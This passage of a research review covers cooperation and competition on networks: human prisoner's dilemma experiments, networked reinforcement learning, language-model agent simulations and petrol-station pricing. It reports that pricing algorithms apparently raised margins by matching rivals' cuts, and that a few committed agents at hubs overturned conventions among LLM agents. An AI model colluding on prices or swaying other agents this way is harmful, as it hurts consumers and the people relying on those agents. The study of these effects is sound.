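How people update their choices offers a better explanation. The Spanish pupils who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected did not show this pattern, and may even have been less likely to cooperate when their neighbours did. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had found the same behaviour on a smaller grid in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*.

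Neighbours' earnings did not help to predict a pupil's next choice. This undermines both theoretical predictions, which assume that players copy successful neighbours. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (Gracia-Lázaro, 2012) showed that if a population consists of steady cooperators, steady defectors and moody conditional cooperators, network structure neither promotes nor inhibits cooperation. That model does not predict the slow decline in cooperation in the experiment, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators who gave up and became defectors.

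Conditional cooperation can also account for the stable cooperation on the rings, because it gives people a reason to cooperate with neighbours they will meet again. Suppose a person's chance of cooperating is higher by s when all their neighbours cooperated than when none did, and rises evenly in between. A player who cooperates pays ck. For each of its k neighbours, the share of cooperating neighbours rises by 1/k, so each is more likely to cooperate in the next round by s/k. The player can therefore expect to gain k × b × s/k = bs in return, which covers the cost if

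b/c > k/s.

This has the same form as the theoretical rule, although nobody copies a successful neighbour. More neighbours make cooperation harder because each person's action has less effect on any one neighbour. If s is between 2/3 and 1, the condition holds for exactly the same three of the nine online combinations as b/c > k does, so the online experiment cannot distinguish reciprocity from imitation. The calculation is only a sketch because it ignores later rounds and treats people who have just defected like everyone else.

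The two studies are therefore compatible. The overall pattern of links may make little difference, as the Spanish experiment found, while a few lasting neighbours can sustain cooperation if the benefits are high enough. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) similarly argues that local interaction helps because it makes direct reciprocity possible. It cites evidence that people cooperate more when they can choose a separate action towards each neighbour. This supports the argument because a person can then punish a defector without hurting neighbours who cooperate.

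Rand and colleagues found that cooperators formed clusters when b/c was greater than k. Either imitation or conditional cooperation could explain this, since both make neighbours behave alike. An experiment that kept b/c above k but hid what neighbours earn could help distinguish them, because people could still respond to cooperation but could no longer copy the most successful neighbour. Several earlier experiments hid earnings, but in those b/c, or its equivalent, was not greater than k.

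Even if people respond to their neighbours' actions, their reasons remain uncertain. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) explains the Spanish data with a model in which people weigh their own payoff against conforming to what others do. But someone who wants to return a favour may make the same choices in these games as someone who wants to fit in.

### What short sessions with small stakes leave open

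Behaviour in some groups was still changing when the experiments ended. In the game with a 95% chance of a triangle, for example, activity was still falling after 40 rounds. The sessions were also far too short to test theories about the very long run. In Ellison's model, if people on a ring with two neighbours on each side made mistakes 5% of the time, the risk-dominant action would take about 400 rounds to take over, ignoring constant factors.

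Participants usually had only a few dollars or euros at stake in a trial, and at most about 40 euros in the Spanish experiment. Larger sums might make people less willing to compromise. In the trials with opposing preferences, students agreed in 19 of 27 cases when both sides stood to gain an extra $0.50 from their favourite colour, but in only 14 of 27 when the extra was $1. That difference could be due to chance, and it is weak evidence of how a business would act if it might lose its main source of income.

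Most of these experiments also prevented people from choosing their neighbours. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that cooperation stayed high when participants could change their links frequently. People tended to drop defectors and form links with cooperators, which gave everyone a further reason to cooperate. Experiments with fixed links may therefore underestimate cooperation among people who can easily leave a bad partner, but they better represent neighbours who cannot move.

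## Simulations with learning agents and language models

Researchers can also run these games with computer programs in place of people. Some programs use reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts with no knowledge of the game and gradually shifts towards actions that have brought high rewards. Others use large language models, which start with patterns of behaviour learned from human text. There are theorems about when local information is enough for reinforcement learners, but so far only simulations for language models.

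### Learning from nearby rewards

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) studies agents who all try to maximise the average reward across the network. In one example, an epidemic spreads between neighbouring places, such as towns. Each place is either infected or not, and chooses how much to spend on protection. In each step it earns 1 if it is uninfected and 0 if it is infected, minus what it spends. Its risk of infection depends on its own protection and on how many of its neighbours are infected.

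To improve its policy (its rule for choosing actions), a town needs to estimate the future reward from the current situation. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. If each town has two states and two actions, 100 towns have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, combinations of states and actions, which is far too many to learn about separately.

A town can ignore most of these combinations because influence travels only one link per step. Anything more than κ links away cannot affect a town's reward until κ + 1 steps later. The rewards from then on are worth at most γ^(κ+1) times the largest possible total. If γ is 0.5, a town that ignores everything more than 6 links away misjudges its future reward by less than 1% of that total. On a ring, this leaves 13 towns to consider, however many there are.

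The guarantee is weaker for patient agents. If γ is 0.9, the same precision requires looking 43 links away. In many systems, though, the starting state soon stops mattering. If the distance between each town's current and long-run behaviour at least halves with every step, 4 links are enough. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) covers agents who do not discount the future. For them, influence provably fades with distance if the interactions between neighbours are weak enough.

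In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent estimates its own future reward from what happens within κ links of it. It then adjusts its policy to raise the estimated rewards of all agents within that distance. After training, each agent chooses its actions based only on its own state and no longer needs to communicate.

This argument shows that local estimates are accurate, but not that local policies are good. An agent who sees only part of the network might do much worse than one who sees all of it. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) proves that if agents cooperate and receive a bonus for randomising, some policy that uses only the states within κ links of each agent comes close to the best policy that uses every state. The paper's algorithm finds a policy that is nearly as good. The gap from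 the best policy shrinks as a power of κ, which is slower than the exponential rate for the estimates.

### How cooperative learners get stuck

Without such a bonus, Qu and colleagues guarantee only that agents approach a stationary point, where no small change in their policies would noticeably raise the average reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give an example of a poor stationary point in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*. Two agents with the same goal each choose a or b, and they get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 if they differ. If each starts by choosing a less than a third of the time, b is the better reply for both, so they learn to always choose b and earn 1 instead of 2. A single learner controlling both actions would find the better outcome.

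Zhang and colleagues give another example, in which hidden information causes learning to stop at a point that is not even a Nash equilibrium. An agent who sees only its own state learns from an average over situations it cannot tell apart. Small adjustments to its policy do not reveal that a large change could alter how often those situations arise.

They prove that a strong enough bonus for randomising can remove these traps. In the two-agent example, if the bonus is the entropy of each agent's policy, in natural logarithms, there is a single optimum, at which each agent chooses action a about 80% of the time. The agents can no longer get stuck at b, but they earn only 1.33 on average. The theorem therefore guarantees the highest total of reward and bonus, but the reward alone may be well below its maximum.

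### Selfish learners

When each agent adjusts its policy to raise only its own reward, the goal of learning becomes a Nash equilibrium. One agent's improvement can make another's policy worse, so learning may cycle, as it does in matching pennies. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games*, rule this out by assuming that each agent has a local potential function. When any agent within a certain distance changes its policy, this function changes by the same amount as that agent's long-run reward.

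One example is a road network in which commuters choose a road or wait at each step. Each step before arrival reduces a commuter's payoff by a fixed amount. Taking a road reduces it further, by the number of people who choose the same road, and waiting avoids this second reduction. Two commuters are neighbours if they could be in the same place at the same time before reaching their destinations.

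Zhou and colleagues measure how much an agent could gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over all the policies tried during training. The number of observations needed to bring this average down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as much data. This number does not depend on how many agents there are. Ignoring distant agents and simplifying the estimates both leave errors that more data cannot remove. A low average does not guarantee that the final policy is close to an equilibrium.

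*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) gives a guarantee for the final policy in a different class of games, where at each step the players play a polymatrix game in which their rewards sum to zero. Players repeatedly shift probability towards actions that do well against the others' current policies, again with a small bonus for randomising. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to 1/ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

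This result assumes that every player knows the rules of the game and sees everyone's current policy, not just its neighbours'. It also assumes that only players linked to all the others can influence how the state changes, and that the game ends after a fixed number of steps. If the game goes on forever, finding an approximate equilibrium in policies that do not change over time is PPAD-hard.

*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) points out that, in general games with changing states, this difficulty extends to coarse correlated equilibria, where players decide whether to follow a recommendation before seeing it. In one-shot graphical games, by contrast, correlated equilibria are always easy to compute.

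When players' influence on each other fades with distance, as described in the section on effort, a simulation can represent a much larger system. Neuman and Tuschmann prove that equilibria converge as networks grow, provided that the surroundings of a randomly chosen player also converge. There is no comparable theorem for language models.

### Language models in place of pupils

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the large Spanish prisoner's dilemma experiment with language models, using the same networks and payoffs. Each agent received a prompt listing its neighbours' last choices and their earnings per link. It then chose GREEN or BROWN, which stood for cooperation and defection.

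In a first test, nine open-weight models played on the grid. Cooperation differed widely between them, although the incentives and the network were the same. A version of Llama 4 was used for the main comparisons because it came closest to the pupils' average, so its similarity to the pupils is partly a result of selection.

The table gives average cooperation rates. "Spread" is the standard deviation of individual rates, in percentage points.

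| Network | Neighbours | Pupils' average | Llama 4's average | Pupils' spread | Llama 4's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Grid | Reshuffled | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Unequal degrees | Fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Unequal degrees | Reshuffled | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Cooperation among the simulated agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among the pupils, and the two fixed networks again gave similar results. But on the network with unequal degrees, reshuffling neighbours went with more cooperation among the simulated agents and less among the pupils.

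The simulation matched individual pupils less well. On the fixed grid, the simulated agents were almost interchangeable. Identical agents who each cooperated at random 29.1% of the time over 51 rounds would have a spread of about 6.4 percentage points, close to the 6.9 observed. The pupils, by contrast, included both steady cooperators and steady defectors.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from the pupils. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared how often pupils and agents cooperated after seeing a given share of their neighbours do so. On the fixed grid, the rates differed by an average of 39 percentage points among those who had just cooperated and 22 points among those who had just defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with programs that chose at random reduced these differences to 25 and 17 points. The patterns were consistent across twenty repeated runs,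 so chance in a single run does not explain the mismatch.

The simulation thus reproduced much of the group's behaviour but not the decisions behind it, so it would be a poor guide to how people would react if, for example, a researcher hid their neighbours' choices.

### Giving personalities to hubs

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave language-model agents personalities from the Myers-Briggs typology, which sorts people into 16 types. Fifty copies of Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got nothing. Agents could cooperate with some neighbours and defect against others. Their prompts included past moves, the neighbour's personality type and the share of their neighbours who had cooperated in the last round.

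On a network with a few highly connected hubs, Qiu changed the personalities of the five agents with the most links. The cooperation rate was 67.5% when they were all "Consuls", a sociable type, and 28.0% when they were all "Commanders", a goal-driven type. With random personalities it was 43.8%. Qiu repeated the test with two other random starting points and with larger networks:

| Agents | Random personalities | Consul hubs | Commander hubs |
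|---|---|---|---|
| 50, original run | 43.8% | 67.5% | 28.0% |
| 50, second run | 56.5% | 70.4% | 36.8% |
| 50, third run | 49.2% | 54.8% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 66.9% | 31.0% |
| 300 | 46.2% | 61.5% | 38.8% |

The direction is consistent, but the size is not. In the third run, Consul hubs raised cooperation by less than 6 points.

Much of the effect may also be direct. The rate counts links on which both agents cooperate, and in a network of this kind the five best-connected agents are typically on about half of all links. If cooperation stayed at 43.8% on the other links, the overall rate would be about 22% if cooperation always failed on the hubs' links and about 72% if it always succeeded. The original results lie between these figures, so they could arise even if hubs had no effect on how other agents treated each other.

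Qiu also found more cooperation on a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, than on networks with random shortcuts. Qiu's explanation, that tightly knit groups protect cooperators, cannot account for the difference, because the regular network had the least clustering of the four tested. The cooperation rate on the regular network also varied from 48% to 65% across the three runs, which is more than the difference between networks in any one run.

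### Conventions and committed minorities

In the naming game, two linked agents each choose a word and score if the words match. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulates the game with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Running that many agents as live models would be too expensive, so the simulation used the recorded probabilities of four models (Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, QwQ and Phi-4) choosing each of two words, given the agent's last five interactions. The researchers ran each combination of model, word pair, network and population size 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest populations.

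For every model except Llama, agents reached agreement fastest when any two could meet. With QwQ, agreement took up to 12 times as long on a random network where each agent had four neighbours. With 16 neighbours, it took at most 1.8 times as long.

The network occasionally changed which word won. With 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of runs on the four-neighbour network. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any two could meet, but always agreed when each had four fixed neighbours. They also failed to agree when the simulation reshuffled the neighbours before every interaction, so agreement depended on keeping the same neighbours.

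Passaro and colleagues then tested how many committed agents, who always use the other word, are needed to overturn an established convention. They defined the threshold as the share of committed agents at which the population switches in half of the runs. On a network of 10,000 agents with large hubs, the median threshold was about 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest links.

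These thresholds seem to reflect how often the committed agents interact. Each link is equally likely to be active, so agents with more links interact more. The best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they fill about 16% of the places in interactions. The least connected 35% have four or five links each and also fill about 16%. All three thresholds therefore correspond to roughly the same share of interactions.

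A defender might remove much of the hubs' advantage by limiting how often they interact. The risk depends on both the number of committed agents and how many links they have.

The thresholds also depend heavily on the model and the word. With committed agents placed at random, the median share needed to overturn Phi-4's preferred word was 29% when any two agents could meet and 13% on the four-neighbour network. For Llama's preferred word, it was 24% when any two agents could meet and 31% on the network. In some cases, Llama agents abandoned an established word without any committed agents.

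### Prompts, models and training data

Small changes in wording can affect agents' earnings more than the network does. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, repeated a search experiment by Mason and Watts. It is not a local game, because links carry information but do not affect payoffs. Groups of 16 agents looked for the highest point on a hidden landscape. Adding one sentence that told agents to make their first guess at random raised their earnings by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks. Without that sentence, the network had no significant effect.

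Qiu's personality prompts partly test whether the model follows a description of itself. The description of a Consul includes valuing "harmony and cooperation", and the prompt then asks the agent whether it will COOPERATE or DEFECT. Official descriptions of the types gave similar results in two-player games, so the exact wording does not fully explain the results. In the Spanish comparison, by contrast, telling agents that they were students or giving them a gender made little difference.

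The choice of model can matter even more. On Qiu's regular network, the cooperation rate was 48% with Llama 3.2, 14% with Gemma 3 and 6% with Qwen 2.5. Moving Llama agents to a different network changed the rate by at most 11 percentage points. Running more copies of the same model shows only how that model behaves, not how much models differ.

Models may also recognise the game from their training data. Qiu's prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, so agents could repeat what they had read about it without working out what the payoffs implied. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used colour names to make recognition less likely, but a model could still recognise the structure of the payoffs. The pupils' results were published in 2012 and may also have been in the training data. A stronger test would change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes a mistake.

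How much these problems matter depends on the study's purpose. If language models are standing in for people, any difference between their decisions and people's is a flaw. If the study asks how AI agents will behave when they work together, researchers need to measure the agents' own tendencies, including those that come from training. The results then apply most directly to the models and prompts tested.

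These studies used models from 2023 to 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced in many uses. Newer models may recognise standard games more easily, reason further ahead or follow personality descriptions less literally, so the cooperation rates here are weak evidence of how they would behave. The advantage of committed hubs is more likely to hold for newer models, because it comes largely from how often hubs interact and it appeared with all four models tested.

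## Evidence from real markets and running systems

Researchers studying a real market have to infer from behaviour which agents are linked, often using little more than prices, whereas in experiments and simulations they set the links themselves. Much of the evidence comes from petrol stations, because they have fixed locations, sell nearly identical products and post their prices.

### Why neighbours' prices move together

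Similar prices at neighbouring petrol stations don't show that the stations respond to each other. Suppose that in one town each station's price is half its own cost plus half the average price in the town. In a second town, stations ignore each other's prices, but each charges half its own cost plus half the town's average cost, perhaps because high wages raise both costs and what customers will pay. In both towns the average price equals the average cost, so the two pricing rules give the same prices for the same costs, and no amount of data on prices and costs could distinguish them.

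Charles Manski described this reflection problem in 1993. He chose the name because the problem resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together without knowing which causes the other to move.

The problem is easier to solve if each station responds to a few particular neighbours instead of the town's average. Researchers can then look for an instrument, something that changes a neighbour's price but affects the station only through that price. In the long row of sellers described earlier, for example, a cost increase of 1 at one seller raises its own price by 0.577, the next seller's by 0.155 and the one after that by 0.041. Dividing 0.155 by the sum of 0.577 and 0.041 shows that a seller raises its price by a quarter of its neighbours' total increase. If every seller's cost rose by 1 instead, all prices would rise by 1, and it would look as if sellers matched their neighbours'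 prices.

An instrument produces a wrong estimate if it also affects the station directly. For example, if wages rise near the neighbour and workers there sometimes buy from the station too, the station may raise its price because its customers are richer, even when it ignores its neighbour.

### Petrol terminals and their nearest rivals

Pinkse, Slade and Brett (2002), in *Spatial Price Competition*, used instruments to find out which rivals matter in the American wholesale petrol market. They studied 305 terminals, the depots where wholesalers load their trucks, and used the prices of unbranded regular petrol in a single week of October 1993. Their equation for the price at terminal i is

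pᵢ = the sum over other terminals j of g(dᵢⱼ) · pⱼ, plus the effects of local demand and costs, plus an error,

where dᵢⱼ describes how close i and j are. The function g gives the response to a rival at that closeness. Pinkse and colleagues did not choose its shape in advance. They built it from polynomials and let the data determine the coefficients, though they assumed that the same g applies to every pair of terminals.

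Pinkse and colleagues used the population, household income, wages and number of sellers at rival terminals as instruments. These vary from place to place. If they all varied only by region, two neighbours would share the same values, and the researchers could not separate a terminal's response to its neighbour's price from the effect of its own circumstances. They also tested whether the rivals' characteristics directly affected a terminal's price, and found no significant sign that they did.

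The table shows simpler estimates, in which the response to each kind of rival is a fixed number. Each estimate is the change in a terminal's price, in cents, when one rival of that kind raises its price by 1 cent. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Kind of rival | Average number | Each kind considered alone | All kinds together |
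|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.92 (0.18) | 0.59 (0.15) |
| Shares a market boundary | 6 | 0.17 (0.02) | −0.07 (0.09) |
| Shares a boundary with the same third terminal | 20 | 0.07 (0.01) | 0.03 (0.03) |

The "nearest neighbour" is the rival with the lowest price after adding the cost of trucking the petrol to the terminal's own location. When the equation included every kind of rival, only this one had a clear effect. The flexible version gave the same result, and also showed that terminals responded almost as much to a nearest neighbour more than 200 kilometres away as to one close by. Pinkse and colleagues suggest this is because a small price change can lead buyers on the boundary between two terminals to switch, however far apart the terminals are.

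This is good evidence that the nearest rival matters most, but weaker evidence that the others don't matter. The estimate for terminals that share a boundary is compatible with a response of up to about 0.1 to each. A typical terminal has six such neighbours, so their combined effect could be as large as the nearest rival's.

The size of the response is also uncertain. In the model behind the equation, the response to a rival is half the share of lost customers who would switch to that rival, so it should not exceed 0.5. The estimate of 0.92 is well above this. It may include responses to other rivals or the effect of costs that neighbours share, or sellers may follow a different rule, such as matching each other's prices. The size matters because each terminal's response can prompt a further response from its rival. Suppose two terminals are each other's nearest neighbours, and each changes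 its price by s cents for every 1-cent change in the other's. If something raises one terminal's price by 1 cent before the other reacts, its price ends up 1/(1 − s²) cents higher. That is about 1.5 cents if s is 0.59 and 6.5 cents if s is 0.92.

If each seller changed its price by more than $1 for every $1 change in its neighbours' prices, prices would never settle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a similar case from 2011, in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

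Pinkse and colleagues drew a map joining each terminal to its nearest neighbour, which divided the country into many small, separate groups. Seattle, Tacoma and Anacortes formed one group. The model predicts that closing the Seattle terminal would raise wholesale prices in the other two cities by more than 3 cents a gallon. In Hotelling's model, by contrast, a chain of neighbours connects all the sellers.

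Some of this fragmentation is inevitable, however. A path that starts at any terminal and keeps moving to the nearest neighbour by distance never takes a longer step than the one before, so it ends at two terminals that are each other's nearest. A large scatter of points will almost always split into many such groups. The map therefore shows separate markets only if rivals other than the nearest have little effect.

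### Who counts as a neighbour

Another way to measure local competition is to track how prices change when a rival opens. *The Effects of Competition in the Retail Gasoline Industry* does this using prices and exact locations for all petrol stations in California. When a new station opened, existing stations nearby immediately cut their prices by 2.7 cents, about 7% of their estimated markup, and the cut lasted. A revised version of the paper adds that the effect faded with distance.

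When a station closed, nearby prices did not change, though they should have risen if losing a neighbour had the opposite effect of gaining one. The first version attributes this to the kind of stations that close, which tend to be on quieter roads and in places with more competition, so losing them barely reduces the pressure on the others. A network model that treats all links as equal would not capture this difference.

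Links based on distance may also be wrong. *Spatial differentiation in retail markets for gasoline* (Houde, 2008) models customers as spread along their route to work rather than at a fixed address. Two stations on the same busy road can then compete for the same drivers even if they are far apart, while a station round the corner from one of them may have different customers. Theorists usually take the network as given and experimenters create it, but only data from real markets can show which links exist there.

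### Pricing algorithms at German petrol stations

Around 2017, software that sets prices with machine learning became widely available to German petrol stations. Stations have to report every price change to a public database almost immediately, so the software can track neighbouring stations' prices continuously. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the same database in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study what happened to margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

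In a 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They looked at how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. If the breaks in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. They identified 3,323 adopters this way, and most of the breaks came in the spring and summer of 2017. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of 6 changes a day to 9.

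The final version used somewhat different signs of adoption, according to a summary with the same title by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The final version kept the number of price changes and the speed of reaction, and added how strongly prices responded to crude oil prices and local weather. About a fifth of stations again counted as adopters.

Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as better management. Assad and colleagues therefore instrumented for a station's adoption with the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's head office can make adoption easier through training and technical support, and its decision to do so should not depend on conditions at any one station.

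Higher margins alone would not show that the software weakens competition, because it might just be better at predicting demand. A station with no rivals would benefit from better predictions too, so Assad and colleagues examined stations that were alone in their postcode. They also compared postcodes with two stations according to how many had adopted. The 2021 draft gives these changes in the average margin, which was about 8 cents per litre without the software:

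| Stations in the postcode | Change in margin, cents per litre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One, which adopts | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| Two, one of which adopts | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two, both of which adopt | +3.2 | 1.2 |
| Both adopt: first six months | +0.6 | 0.4 |
| Both adopt: seven to twelve months | +1.2 | 0.6 |
| Both adopt: after a year | +3.9 | 1.8 |

Margins rose by 38% when both stations adopted the pricing programs, and did not change significantly when only one did. Most of the rise came after a year. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as the time the programs needed to learn that price cuts are unprofitable. A laboratory session is far too short to reveal such a slow change.

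When both stations had adopted the software, each also became 18 percentage points more likely to follow a rival's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In markets without the software, the usually more expensive station undercut the other on about 10% of days. This practically stopped where both had adopted it. In Salop's model, a shop gains customers by cutting its price because its neighbours keep theirs the same. If a neighbour follows within minutes, the cut wins few customers and lowers both shops' margins.

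### How strong the German evidence is

The main comparison rests on few markets. Of roughly 1,300 postcodes with two stations, only about 100 had two adopters by the end of 2018, and the researchers could follow few of them for much more than a year. The 3.2-cent increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.6 cents. The result for stations without local rivals is also imprecise enough to be compatible with an increase of 0.9 cents, the draft's estimate for adopters with rivals.

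The estimate varies between versions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2020 draft in which margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations that all adopt, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov. In every version, margins rise only if every station in a small market adopts.

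More basically, the breaks in pricing may not mark the arrival of the software. Assad and colleagues based their measures partly on the advertised abilities of a product from the Danish company a2i. A trade magazine had reported that the product was on sale in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there. This does not refute the study, because other companies sold similar software, but nobody has checked the list of adopters against sales.

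The instrument depends on the same inference. If a brand changed its pricing policy for some other reason, many of its stations could show breaks at once, and their margins could change too. The researchers would then attribute the effect of the new policy to the software. Without the instrument, the estimated effect of adoption on a station's margin was almost zero. Assad and colleagues expected this because adopters tended to face more competition, but it means the result depends heavily on the instrument being valid.

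Higher margins also don't necessarily mean that the programs learned to collude. Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that fast, automatic responses can support high prices without the usual collusive strategies. In their model, prices can rise even if only one firm has the better technology. The German data don't support that prediction, because neither station's margin rose when only one adopted a pricing algorithm. But the model also allows high prices when all firms have fast algorithms, which is consistent with the German results.

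People may also interfere with the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. Many did, but there was only limited evidence that this increased collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut prices set by other people's algorithms, which discouraged further adoption. German station owners may interfere less. According to one software company cited in the 2021 draft, 80% to 90% of owners keep the program's default settings.

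The German researchers could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same program. This matters because separate programs that learn to respond to each other are playing a local game, whereas a single program that sets both prices can coordinate them directly. A California lawsuit concerns the second possibility. In June 2026, motorists sued several fuel retailers and the software company Kalibrate, alleging that shared software raised prices by 20 to 30 cents a gallon at more than 1,700 stations (S&P Global, *California gasoline lawsuit shifts focus to retailers after refinery crackdown*, 2026). The alleged increase is roughly ten times the effect of a new station opening nearby.

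The motorists also allege that the software gave stations access to confidential information, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* (2026). These claims are unproven, but if the case goes far enough, it could reveal which stations used the software and when, which Assad and colleagues had to guess.

### Load balancers in use

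Large computer systems also move work between machines, but they rarely resemble the selfish models. Charm++, a system for running scientific programs on many processors, offers a method in which each processor evens out its load only with its neighbours. The processors cooperate, as in diffusion, and no job belongs to a user who moves it for private gain.

Harshitha Menon and Laxmikant Kalé, who work on Charm++, observed in 2013 that purely local methods of balancing load typically leave the work uneven. The row of machines with 1 to 10 jobs is uneven in the same way. They designed an alternative in which processors spread information about their loads like a rumour, so that an overloaded processor can send work to one far away. Menon and Kalé demonstrated this method on up to 131,072 processor cores.

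Large web services usually avoid fixed neighbourhoods. Prequal, a load balancer that Google uses for YouTube, checks how busy a few randomly chosen servers are and how quickly they are responding, then sends the request to one that is lightly loaded and responding quickly. Google's engineers reported in 2024 that it reduced errors and the longest waiting times. This is close to the supermarket model, in which each job compares a few servers newly drawn from the whole system.

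Google controls both the requests and the servers, so Prequal can follow whatever rule is best for the service as a whole. The selfish migration protocol assumes that users move jobs only for their own benefit, and only to neighbouring machines. The performance of Charm++ and Prequal is therefore evidence about how well local or random information works when machines cooperate, but not about whether selfish users would reach an equilibrium or how uneven the loads would be if they did.
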